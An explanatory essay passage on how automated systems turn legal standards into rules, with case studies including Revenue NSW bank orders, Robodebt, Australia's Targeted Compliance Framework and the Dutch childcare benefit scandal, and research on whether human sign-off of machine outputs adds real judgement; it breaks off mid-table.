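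Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, and 5,686 of them (54%) changed the call, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The 54% is not the umpires' error rate, since players challenge only calls that they think are wrong. In a spring 2025 trial, they challenged just 2.6% of called pitches. The league's article *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here's why* (2026) describes how the new definition of the strike zone also affected calls that nobody challenged, because umpires had to adjust to a lower and smaller zone. FanGraphs' *The strike zone is shrinking. Here's how* (2026) found that, for a six-foot batter, the area within which a pitch was more likely than not to be called a strike had shrunk from roughly 454 square inches to 439.

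A smaller strike zone should produce more walks. In the first month of the season, batters walked in 9.8% of their turns, which would be the highest rate since 1950 if it lasted all year. NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* found no direct evidence that the new system caused this, though one catcher said that of course it did and asked what other rules had changed.

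The conversion also changed what counts as a mistake. *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) announced that Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, would now grade them against the new zone. It reasoned that if a zone can overturn an umpire, it is the operative definition of a strike. An umpire who called every pitch as he had in 2025 would therefore see his accuracy score change. The players' union, the MLBPA, pointed out in *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* that a zone based on height alone would also help some players more than others.

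Catchers lost some of the advantage they gained from "framing", the skill of catching a pitch so that a ball looks like a strike, which works on an umpire but not on a camera. Early in the season, TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* (2026) calculated that the average value of the 30 best framers had dropped from 0.704 runs per 100 innings to 0.565. Many players regard framing as part of the game, though someone new to baseball might see it as deceiving the umpire and be glad to see less of it.

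This is one reason the league did not automate every call. It had tried that in the minor leagues, where walks became more common and games dragged. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches at the highest minor-league level, 60% preferred a challenge system, 24% preferred umpires alone and 16% preferred full automation. Under the challenge system, umpires make nearly all calls, and players can invoke the exact rule when a call matters enough to them. This is roughly the reverse of Canada's visa system, where software handles the easy cases and people handle the rest.

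### Solar permits and Danish statutes

In most American towns, a homeowner needs a permit to put solar panels on the roof, and a municipal employee reads the installer's plans before issuing it. In 2021 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre, launched SolarAPP+, software that can check the plans instead. The installer answers questions about the roof, panels and wiring, and if the answers satisfy the building, electrical and fire codes, the software approves the design at once. A 2022 law requires most Californian cities and counties to offer such automated permits.

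Much of what the software checks, such as the size of a wire for a given current, was already a rule. The designers made the rest checkable by limiting which projects qualify. An unusual roof or layout that the questions don't cover goes to a person, as it did before. Part of the judgement also moved to a later stage. Older editions of the US electrical code require installers to work "in a neat and workmanlike manner", and answers on a form can't show that they will, so an inspector still has to go and look at the finished job.

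The laboratory's own reviews found that a typical project got through permitting and inspection two to three weeks sooner with the software. Some of that gap may come from the projects themselves, since only simple ones qualify. Even so, a permit issued in minutes must save some time over one that waits in a queue. But homeowners lose a reviewer's check of the plans. A reviewer might notice something odd that the software's questions don't cover, and now nobody will notice it until the panels are up, when it costs more to fix.

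Denmark goes further and tries to keep standards out of new laws, so that nobody has to convert them into rules later. Its political parties agreed in January 2018 that new laws should be "digital-ready", and since July of that year ministries have had to assess their bills against seven principles. One is that a law should make it possible to process cases wholly or partly by computer. Drafters are therefore expected to prefer objective criteria to discretion, though the policy allows discretion where a case needs it.

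A benefit might be limited to people who are not "living with a partner", a test that two careful clerks could apply differently to a couple with separate bank accounts. Denmark keeps a central register of addresses, so a drafter there who wants a computer to apply the test could replace it with "registered at the same address as another adult". Clerks would then not have to ask claimants about their private lives, which many claimants would welcome. But two students who share a flat would count as a couple, and a real couple could keep the benefit by registering at different addresses.

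The effects of the Danish policy are harder to measure than those of the solar software. A town can compare permits issued before and after it switches to the software. If a Danish bill never contains a discretion, there are no earlier decisions to compare, and a student who loses the benefit cannot know that an official might otherwise have considered her circumstances. An advantage of the policy is that she can still complain to a politician, because drafters and members of parliament make the choice openly, in a bill that people can read and oppose.

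### Who ends up on the wrong side of a rule

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers people its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses people its purpose should cover. The Danish address test could be both at once. It gives the wrong answer about the two students even though its wording clearly settles their cases, unlike cases in Hart's penumbra, where the words leave room for doubt.

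The Stanford hospital system made both errors in December 2020, when it had too few doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its staff. According to Brookings, its formula gave each person points for risk but weighted the danger of dying once infected far more heavily than the danger of becoming infected. The first group included hundreds of senior staff who were working from home, but only five of the 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who treat patients while they train.

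Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A person's chance of dying from the disease is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying once infected. Suppose an older administrator at home has a 1% chance of catching it and, if infected, a 1% chance of dying. A young doctor on a ward has a 25% chance of catching it and, if infected, a 0.05% chance of dying.

| | Chance of infection | Chance of death if infected | Overall chance of death |
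|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator at home | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Doctor on the ward | 25% | 0.05% | 1 in 8,000 |

The doctor is in more danger. A formula that looked only at the middle column would treat the administrator as 20 times more urgent.

Multiplying the two chances would correct this, so part of the problem was that the rule was too crude. Kaplow insisted on separating how detailed a law is from the choice between rules and standards, which concerns when somebody gives the law its content. A detailed formula may fit people's circumstances better than a standard that a busy manager applies by rule of thumb.

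More detail would not have settled everything at Stanford, though. The corrected formula still ignores the patients an infected doctor might infect. To include them, someone would have to say how much a patient's safety counts against a colleague's, and two sensible hospital managers could give different figures. A review did not solve the problem of the people the formula had missed, either. After someone raised it with the team that allocated the doses, the team added two residents to the first group but kept the senior staff at home in it.

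A rule that produces some wrong decisions can still be worth having. If officials applying the original standard would have made more mistakes, or would have favoured people they knew, claimants as a group may be better off with the rule. But a rule's errors fall on the same kind of person every time. The students in the shared flat will lose the benefit every year until the law changes, whereas different officials would probably have refused some of them and believed others.

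### From the counter to the design office

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how discretion in large Dutch agencies moved from the officials who handled cases to the people who turned the law into software. Officials once met claimants and used their own judgement. Later they sat at screens that led them through each case. By the time the paper was written, computers handled routine student grants and traffic fines from start to finish, and the remaining staff built the systems, answered questions or dealt with objections. Zouridis, Marlies van Eck and Bovens returned to this shift in *Automated Discretion* (2020).

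A designer's choice differs from an official's in that it covers every future case and the designer makes it without a claimant present. An official who took "living with a partner" to include flatmates would hear objections from the next pair of students at the counter, while a programmer who built the same reading into a system might never meet anyone it affects.

Banks made the same change when they replaced a local banker's judgement with a credit score and a cut-off. Brookings describes how authority passed from bankers who knew their customers to an underwriting department that saw only the file. A banker could lend to someone promising who just missed the criteria, but in practice this flexibility often helped well-connected people who already seemed like suitable customers. Similarly, replacing an official's judgement with a rule may protect a claimant from prejudice as well as deny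 her sympathy. Whether she benefits depends on who writes the rule and who can see it.

Citron found that people nobody had chosen to make policy could end up writing the rules. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in no federal or state law. Correcting it took about two years. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Staff learned to enter false data to get the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults.

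Most of these were botched determinations, in which the law had settled who qualified but the code applied a different rule. Citron explained that programmers seldom know the policy, that computer languages have too few words for its nuances, and that programmers are tempted to reduce complicated rules to simple yes-or-no questions. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps but made six exceptions, some of which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

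Other changes were harder to call mistakes. Colorado's system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and Citron found no notes explaining whether a programmer or an official had thought the law required this. Publishing the code, one of Citron's proposed remedies, would help outsiders catch rules that contradict the law. But if the law left open whether to ask about begging, the person who wrote the question was making policy, and correcting the code would not be enough. Someone with authority would have to decide whether to ask it, and the public should have a chance to object first.

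Baseball's players had representatives on the committee that approved the challenge system, and they got the zone lowered when it seemed wrong. Danish voters can find out which politicians supported a criterion. In Colorado, contractors and state programmers shaped the rules in tables that claimants could not see. Moving discretion to designers does the most harm when they do not know they have it, because nobody then thinks to ask them for reasons.

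### A separate rule for every case

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that writing a rule for each situation would become easy enough that an agency would not have to choose between a crude rule and an unpredictable standard. A legislature would state a broad goal, such as safe roads. Machines would work out what the goal required of each person and tell her before she acted, through commands that Casey and Niblett called "microdirectives". A driver might see a speed limit on her dashboard that took account of her experience, the traffic and the rain. It would give her the certainty of a rule and fit her case as closely as a standard could.

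Speed limits are not yet set for individual drivers. Some motorways have signs that lower the limit in fog or heavy traffic, but every driver gets the same limit. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to warn drivers about speeding, based on the road's ordinary limit. Baseball's strike zone is closer in one respect because it differs for each batter, who knows his own measurements before the season starts. But it is calculated from his height by a fixed formula, rather than by a machine working out afresh what would make the game better.

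One part of the prediction has come true. Applying a standard to a single case is now cheap, which lowers *s*. Agencies and firms can ask a language model whether a delay was reasonable or a debtor's circumstances were special, but they mostly ask after the delay has happened or the debt exists. A microdirective would have to come beforehand and bind the agency as well as the claimant. Otherwise the claimant has only a forecast of what the agency will decide.

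Casey and Niblett expected legislators to keep setting the goals, which is harder than it sounds. A program designed only to prevent road deaths would limit every car to walking pace. To get a usable speed limit, the legislature would have to say how much delay it would accept to save one life. Politicians have so far been able to leave that figure unstated.

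## Decisions automated as if they were determinations

Major League Baseball and the Danish government knew that they were replacing judgement with rules. Other organisations have automated a judgement without noticing that the law did not settle the answer, or have skipped the work that the judgement required. The person affected receives a letter that looks like the result of a calculation, so she has little reason to think that anyone had a choice.

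| Mistake | Case | Question that nobody properly considered | Did the law leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a discretion | Revenue NSW, Australia | Is taking money from this person's bank account the right way to collect her fine? | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Adding a discretion to the law but not to the program | Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Should this person lose her payment? | Yes, from April 2022 |
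| Treating an estimate as a fact | Robodebt, Australia | What did this person earn in each fortnight? | No |
| Reading the law as leaving no choice | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | How much should this family repay? | Yes, according to a 2019 ruling |
| Treating a mismatch as an error | "Math error" corrections, United States | Does this child qualify as a dependant? | No |

Robodebt and the American corrections automated determinations badly. They did not automate decisions, since what someone earned in a fortnight and whether a child is her dependant are questions with correct answers. But the letters looked much the same, because in each case an agency announced a result as though a rule and the facts had produced it.

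### Orders to the bank

Revenue NSW collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. If someone ignores a fine and several reminders, the agency can order her bank to pay the debt out of her account, without telling her beforehand. Lawyers call this a garnishee order. Only courts used to be able to make these orders, but Revenue NSW has been able to make its own for unpaid fines since 1998.

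Revenue NSW rarely ordered banks to take money from debtors' accounts until it could send the orders electronically. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study of the system, counts 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The later orders applied to many fewer people, about 237,548, because the program often had no record of where a debtor banked and tried one bank after another. From January 2016 it could issue orders without any official approving them. More than 130 rules determined the next step for each debtor, and they favoured bank orders, which cost very little to send and tended to work. Every night the program sent the four biggest banks a file that typically named thousands of people.

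The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reports that some people discovered at the supermarket till that they could not pay for their groceries, and others could not buy a ticket home. Complaints had been rising since the early 2010s, and the Ombudsman began a formal investigation in 2016. At first, neither the Ombudsman nor the complainants knew that software was involved.

Under the state's Fines Act, the commissioner who heads Revenue NSW "may" make a garnishee order, and only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. In October 2020 the barristers James Emmett and Myles Pulsford advised the Ombudsman that both words require a person's judgement. Being satisfied is a state of mind, and the power to make an order does not exist until the commissioner or an authorised public servant reaches it. "May" then gives that person a discretion that nobody else can exercise. Between January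 2016 and March 2019 the program issued orders that no authorised person had considered. The barristers concluded that this process was unlawful because nobody had been satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement or had exercised the discretion.

The commissioner had little discretion. If a fine remains unpaid after the state has tried suspending the debtor's driving licence, or if the state cannot suspend it, enforcement action "is to be taken". The barristers first read this as leaving Revenue NSW only a choice of method, which could be taking money from an account, seizing property or registering a charge on land. Most of what the commissioner had to be satisfied about, such as whether 21 days had passed, was a matter of record that software could check. The program was therefore making a series of determinations followed by one small decision. That decision could still matter a great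 deal to the debtor, because emptying a bank account may leave someone unable to buy food in a way that seizing a television would not.

In March 2019 Revenue NSW added an official to the process. Each day she received a single summary of everyone the program had selected, with green or red lights to show whether the group met the criteria. The summary for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken her more than 20 hours. The program had already used the same criteria to select them, so the lights should always be green unless the code had a fault. Emmett and Pulsford doubted that an official who approved the list because the lights were green was exercising any discretion.

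Revenue NSW later added explanations to the summary and a box for the official to tick, confirming that she had read it and was satisfied. In May 2023 Emmett, now advising with Erin O'Connor Jardine, said that this was not enough, but in August the state's Solicitor General said that it was. Both sides accepted that an official could approve orders in batches, but they disagreed about what she had to consider first. The Solicitor General thought she did not have to compare a bank order with the other methods, partly because doing so for so many orders would be a great burden. The NSW Ombudsman pointed out that this reasoning risked being circular. Parliament passed the Act in 1996, when nobody could have issued a million orders a year, so the present volume cannot show what Parliament intended.

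The Ombudsman nevertheless accepted the Solicitor General's advice. The April 2024 report found that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law in recovering fines from January 2016 to March 2019. The agency's conduct over the next three years was "wrong", because the system did not give officials a clear basis for their decisions or record them properly. Whether the orders made in those three years were lawful depended on what officials were thinking when they approved them, and the Ombudsman had no direct evidence of that. The Ombudsman made no adverse finding about the version in use since March 2022.

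Most of the complaints had stopped long before the legal argument ended. In August 2016 Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave at least $447.70 in each account. Complaints to the Ombudsman fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 two years later, although no official was yet approving the orders. In September 2018 Revenue NSW also began using a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people, and excluded anyone the model rated at least 35% likely to be vulnerable. Complaints fell again. The minimum balance and the model probably helped debtors more than the official's approval that the law required.

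### One word in an Act

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for enough jobs. Repeated failures put a person in the "penalty zone". There, she loses one week's payment for her first failure and two weeks' for her second. After a third, she loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

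Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the payment if they found that someone had persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. The official judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the computer then cancelled the payment. This division of work was sensible because cancellation followed automatically from the official's finding. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official could leave the payment alone if cancelling it would achieve nothing or be the wrong response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

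Nobody changed the program, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that it kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. The officials did not consider the new question either. They were involved throughout the process, but they decided only the old question of whether the person had an excuse.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the amendment, believed it was bringing the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the computer system worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. In April 2021 Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated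 that it did not expect any process to change, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Both agencies had quality checks, but neither agency's were likely to catch the mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that the automatic cancellations did. In September 2023 outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought DEWR had passed the risk on to job seekers by waiting.

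By then the program had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received an average of about $1,445. The Ombudsman judged the compensation process neither fair nor reasonable, because it expected people to find old records to prove the losses the agencies' mistake had caused.

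An official who used the discretion properly might still have cancelled some of these payments. It is hard to know how many, because no official had asked the job seekers why cancellation might be wrong, and by the time DEWR reviewed the cases some of them were more than three years old. The system's ordinary bugs were easier to put right. Two coding errors had kept people in the penalty zone too long, affecting 1,165 job seekers. For each of them there was a correct date on which to leave, and DEWR could calculate it. (The repair introduced a new error that affected 73 people.)

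DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) confirmed that it had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for people who failed to meet these obligations. The government then announced $44 million to fix the system, most of it for "human decision-makers", as The Point (2026) reported. On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two parts of the framework. One cancels the payments of people who fail to meet a reconnection requirement within four weeks, and the other suspends payments to people who refuse work. The provisions behind the 964 cases are due to restart in the first quarter of 2027, according to People Matters (2026).

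The dispute continues. *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the government had invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation as it restarted part of the framework. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) includes objections from five groups on DEWR's reference group. One estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally, which goes far beyond the cancellations the Ombudsman examined. Another complained that DEWR still had no digital protections framework, a set of safeguards that the 2022 Act required it to create.

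### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on what she had earned each fortnight. Tax records showed only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a year. When those records did not match the income she had reported, the agency asked her to explain. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the program spread her pay evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

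Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and the agency deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the program assumed |
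|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0 | 1,000 |
| Deduction from benefit | 0 | 425 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 175 |
| Benefit paid | 600 | 600 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 425 |

The program would demand 13 × 425 = 5,525 from someone who had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. Its arithmetic and the average are both correct. The mistake is to treat the average as a record of what she earned in particular fortnights, when it is only an estimate.

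Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on benefits earns 300 one fortnight and nothing the next, her benefit should fall by 75 in the first fortnight, but her average of 150 produces no deduction. An agency that uses averages to look for debts will miss her and write to people whose averages make them look overpaid, so most of the mistakes it acts on will be against the claimant.

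Departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averages did not prove debts. The agency did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts had no way of learning about his rulings. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government has since refunded money, cancelled debts and, in 2025, agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

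In 2023, a royal commission into the scheme concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman). Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they could also ring the employer and ask for the payslips. The new scheme left that work to the person said to owe the money. The agency had previously done about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and at its busiest the automated system started that many in a week.

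### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If a family could not prove that it had paid its full share, the authority treated it as entitled to nothing and demanded the whole year's benefit back.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80% of it, or €8,000. The parents can prove they paid the nursery €9,500. Under the authority's reading, they must repay all €8,000. If their entitlement instead depends on the costs they can prove, they are due 80% of €9,500, or €7,600, and must repay €400.

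For years the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld the authority's reading. It also held that the authority had to recover the full amount, whatever this did to the family. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position on both points. It now read the same legislation as allowing parents to keep benefit in proportion to the costs they had proved, and as giving the authority discretion to weigh a family's circumstances before deciding how much to reclaim.

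Parents had meanwhile run up debts of tens of thousands of euros. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought for a group of families whose benefits the authority had stopped because of suspicions about their childminding agency. The national ombudsman took up their case in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing it. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

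This was only partly a scandal about an algorithm, though people often describe it that way. The authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so it affected who would face the harsh reading of the law. But officials had adopted that reading and judges had approved it, and applying it with paper files could have ruined the same families.

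Until October 2019 the court's rulings made the repayment a determination for the authority's clerks, as the careless-statement cases were for English trial judges in 1955. But the authority had more freedom than its clerks. It had helped establish the strict reading by defending it in court, and it could have argued for a milder one or asked parliament to change the law.

### Arithmetic that isn't arithmetic

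An American taxpayer can normally go to court before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects more tax than she declared. Congress made an exception for "math errors". If she has added two lines wrongly, the IRS can correct the total at once and send her a notice. If she objects within 60 days, the IRS must withdraw the correction and use its ordinary procedure. If she misses the deadline, she can no longer take the matter to the Tax Court.

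This makes sense for real arithmetic, because a sum can be checked without a hearing. But Congress has gradually extended the term to problems that don't involve arithmetic, such as a missing or incorrect Social Security number for a dependent child. A computer compares the return with government records, and if the child's name and number don't match, the IRS can refuse the tax benefits claimed for her. A parent who swaps two digits, or whose daughter has changed her surname, may lose money that the family is entitled to.

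The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS, studied these corrections on returns for 2009. The IRS later reversed at least part of the correction on 55% of the returns. It could have resolved 56% of the errors from information it already held, such as the number the family had given for the same child in an earlier year.

In many of these cases the computer correctly identified a wrong number, but that did not mean the child did not qualify. The reversal rate also leaves out families who were entitled to the money but never replied, perhaps because the notice was hard to understand. In 2021 the IRS sent millions of notices about pandemic payments without mentioning the 60-day deadline. A 2025 law requires each notice to explain the specific correction and state the deadline clearly.

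### What might have given the mistakes away

In all of these cases the people affected had to do much of the work of correcting the errors. Debtors in New South Wales had to ask for refunds, and Dutch parents had to produce years of receipts. Under Robodebt and the American corrections, silence also counted as agreement. Someone may leave a letter unanswered because she accepts what it says, because she has moved house, or because she assumes that the government's computer has calculated correctly. An agency that counts all of these people as agreeing will overestimate its program's accuracy.

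Complaints are a poor guide for the same reason. In 2018–19 Revenue NSW received 557 refund requests over its orders, fewer than one for every 400 people the orders covered. The system was unlawful for most of that year, yet a manager might have taken the low number of requests as proof that it worked. A high reversal rate is more informative but, as in baseball, it covers only the results that people challenged. To find out how often the program is wrong about everyone else, the manager would have to pick cases at random and have someone work through them from the beginning.

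A sudden rise in volume is easier to notice. Revenue NSW's orders increased more than 200-fold in eight years, and the number of people ignoring their fines almost certainly did not grow that much. Such a rise can have a harmless cause, since software that issues solar permits in minutes will also issue a lot of them. But it shows that the agency has changed how it does the work, so somebody should check which parts of the old work have disappeared. For Robodebt, that check would have found that the telephone call to the employer was gone.

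The most useful check would probably have been to ask an agency's staff, for each "may" and each "satisfied" in the Act, who considers the question and when. Revenue NSW could not have answered before March 2019, nor could DEWR after April 2022. The Australian guide's advice to link each of a program's rules to a section of the Act would also have helped, because Parliament had amended the section on which the cancellations rested. Neither check would have caught Robodebt's false debts, where the facts were wrong, or the Dutch demands, where the courts agreed that there was no discretion.

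Legal advice helps only if an agency asks for it and acts on it. In December 2018 the NSW Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW obtain legal advice. Almost a year later Revenue NSW had not done so and said it saw no need, because an official now approved the orders. The Ombudsman therefore commissioned its own advice. The departments behind Robodebt failed in a worse way, because they did not act on a warning they had received before the scheme started.

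### What the computer added

Officials can make every one of these mistakes by hand. The Australian department that refused benefits to all school leavers until the end of the summer holidays fettered its discretion through a staff instruction alone. When Revenue NSW's debtors rang to say that their accounts were empty, staff at one time gave each of them an initial refund of $100, whatever their circumstances, and some staff suggested borrowing from relatives. Services Australia's officials did not consider whether to cancel a payment even though they had the person's file in front of them. Removing the automation alone would probably not have given any of these people a more thoughtful answer.

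They would have made far fewer mistakes, though. If an official needed ten minutes to consider each garnishee order, 1.6 million orders would have taken about 267,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 160 people. Revenue NSW would have had to request funding for them, and someone would have asked whether the orders were worth the expense. Once an order cost almost nothing, there was little reason not to send another. If the first attempt recovered only part of a debt, the rules allowed up to 16 more automatic orders against the same person in the following year.

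The faster an automated system runs, the more harm a delay in stopping it can do. DEWR took almost ten months to stop its unlawful cancellations, which was bad even though they affected fewer than a thousand people in over two years. If an agency took as long to stop a system that starts 20,000 reviews a week, the system would start about 860,000 reviews during the delay.

A program's mistakes are in one respect easier to correct than a person's. A program treats everyone in the same position alike and keeps a record, so DEWR could list the people whose payments it had wrongly cancelled. If officials had each interpreted the Act themselves, some would have got it right, and finding the wrong cancellations would have meant reading every file. Revenue NSW could also protect a minimum balance in every account by changing one instruction to the banks, without retraining anyone.

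Automation also removes the clerks who might have told a manager that a result was absurd. If 50 clerks do the work, only one has to speak up. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, an official recorded the failure and the computer then cancelled the payment, so she never had to cancel it herself as a separate step.

An objection might not have changed anything, though, because some people did object without success. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt cases, warned the head of her department that the scheme was taking money that people did not owe. The scheme continued for more than two years. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

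## When human sign-off adds no judgement

After failures like these, the usual remedy is to have a person approve the machine's output. Revenue NSW did this in 2019, when an official began approving bank orders from a daily summary that could cover thousands of people. Such an approval is a human decision only if the person considers each case and could reach a different result.

### What approval has to include

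Suppose a program recommends refusing a debt waiver, and the refusal takes effect once an official approves it. Her approval is a decision if five conditions hold:

- she can see the facts of the case, including any that the program did not use;
- she has enough time to consider them;
- she knows the law and the program well enough to recognise a bad recommendation;
- she has the authority to reject it, and will not suffer for doing so;
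- there is a real chance that considering the case will lead her to a different result.

The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* lists conditions much like the first four. It adds that the official should be able to explain the system's part in the decision and ask for changes to it.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check. An official who agrees with the program a hundred times in a row may have read every file and found nothing wrong. But her record of approvals can't show whether she would have noticed a letter from a hospital in the hundredth file and then granted the waiver.

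In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to make this condition more exact. They count a machine's question to a person as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or cancel, they call her role trivial monitoring. They call it endpoint action if she picks from several routes at the end, and involved interaction if she and the planner work out the route together.

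They accept that the power to stop the machine matters for safety, but they do not count it as a real question. That undervalues a veto in some offices. An official who cancels an order to empty someone's bank account has settled what the debtor cares about. But if an official can only stop a refusal and cannot grant the waiver, the claimant still owes the money.

### Approval in name only

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if it is fully automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the results. He lists seven signs of this: the person has little time, few qualifications, heavy liability, little support or incomplete information, has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round, or hardly ever disagrees with it.

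Time is often the easiest of these to measure. Wagner cites an estimate that European border guards have 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each post. A driver whose car has been steering itself needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, so she can do little to prevent a sudden crash.

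Heavy liability gives an approver a strong motive to be careful, but Wagner treats it as a warning, because a firm may be employing her mainly to take the blame. A firm can also have a legal motive for adding a person, since many rules on automated decisions stop applying once someone approves the result. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this loophole in Europe. Wagner would apply the rules to quasi-automated systems too, so that a firm could escape them only by giving its staff proper time, training and authority.

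Governments have relied heavily on human approval anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green has two objections to these policies. The first is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges, by contrast, often detain defendants whom a risk-scoring tool recommends releasing. The second objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a poor algorithm. Two state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing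 because the judges could decide how much weight to give them.

The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about the police. A face match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may put a higher value on preventing crime. That choice would be defensible, even if many people would reject it. But Green also reports that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend. By contrast, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

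Green would instead require the agency to justify the whole arrangement before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. This would stop an agency from assuming that oversight works. Justifying the arrangement is easier for predictions than for waivers, though, because there are no correct answers to check waiver decisions against.

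### How much an approver contributes

Deference remains a problem with more recent AI systems. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course that covered checking such advice. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged about 73%, and the others averaged about 85%. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the second group. Still, the training did not enable the first group to catch every error.

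Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure what the person adds. They start from how well one could predict the final outcomes by looking only at the machine's output. The person's share is whatever remains unexplained:

person's share = uncertainty about the outcome once the machine's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the outcome beforehand.

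They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome in which "yes" has probability *q*, the entropy is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

Suppose a program recommends refusing half of all claims, and an official follows its recommendations to pay and to refuse equally often. Her share falls quickly as she agrees with it more:

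| How often she follows the program | Her share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
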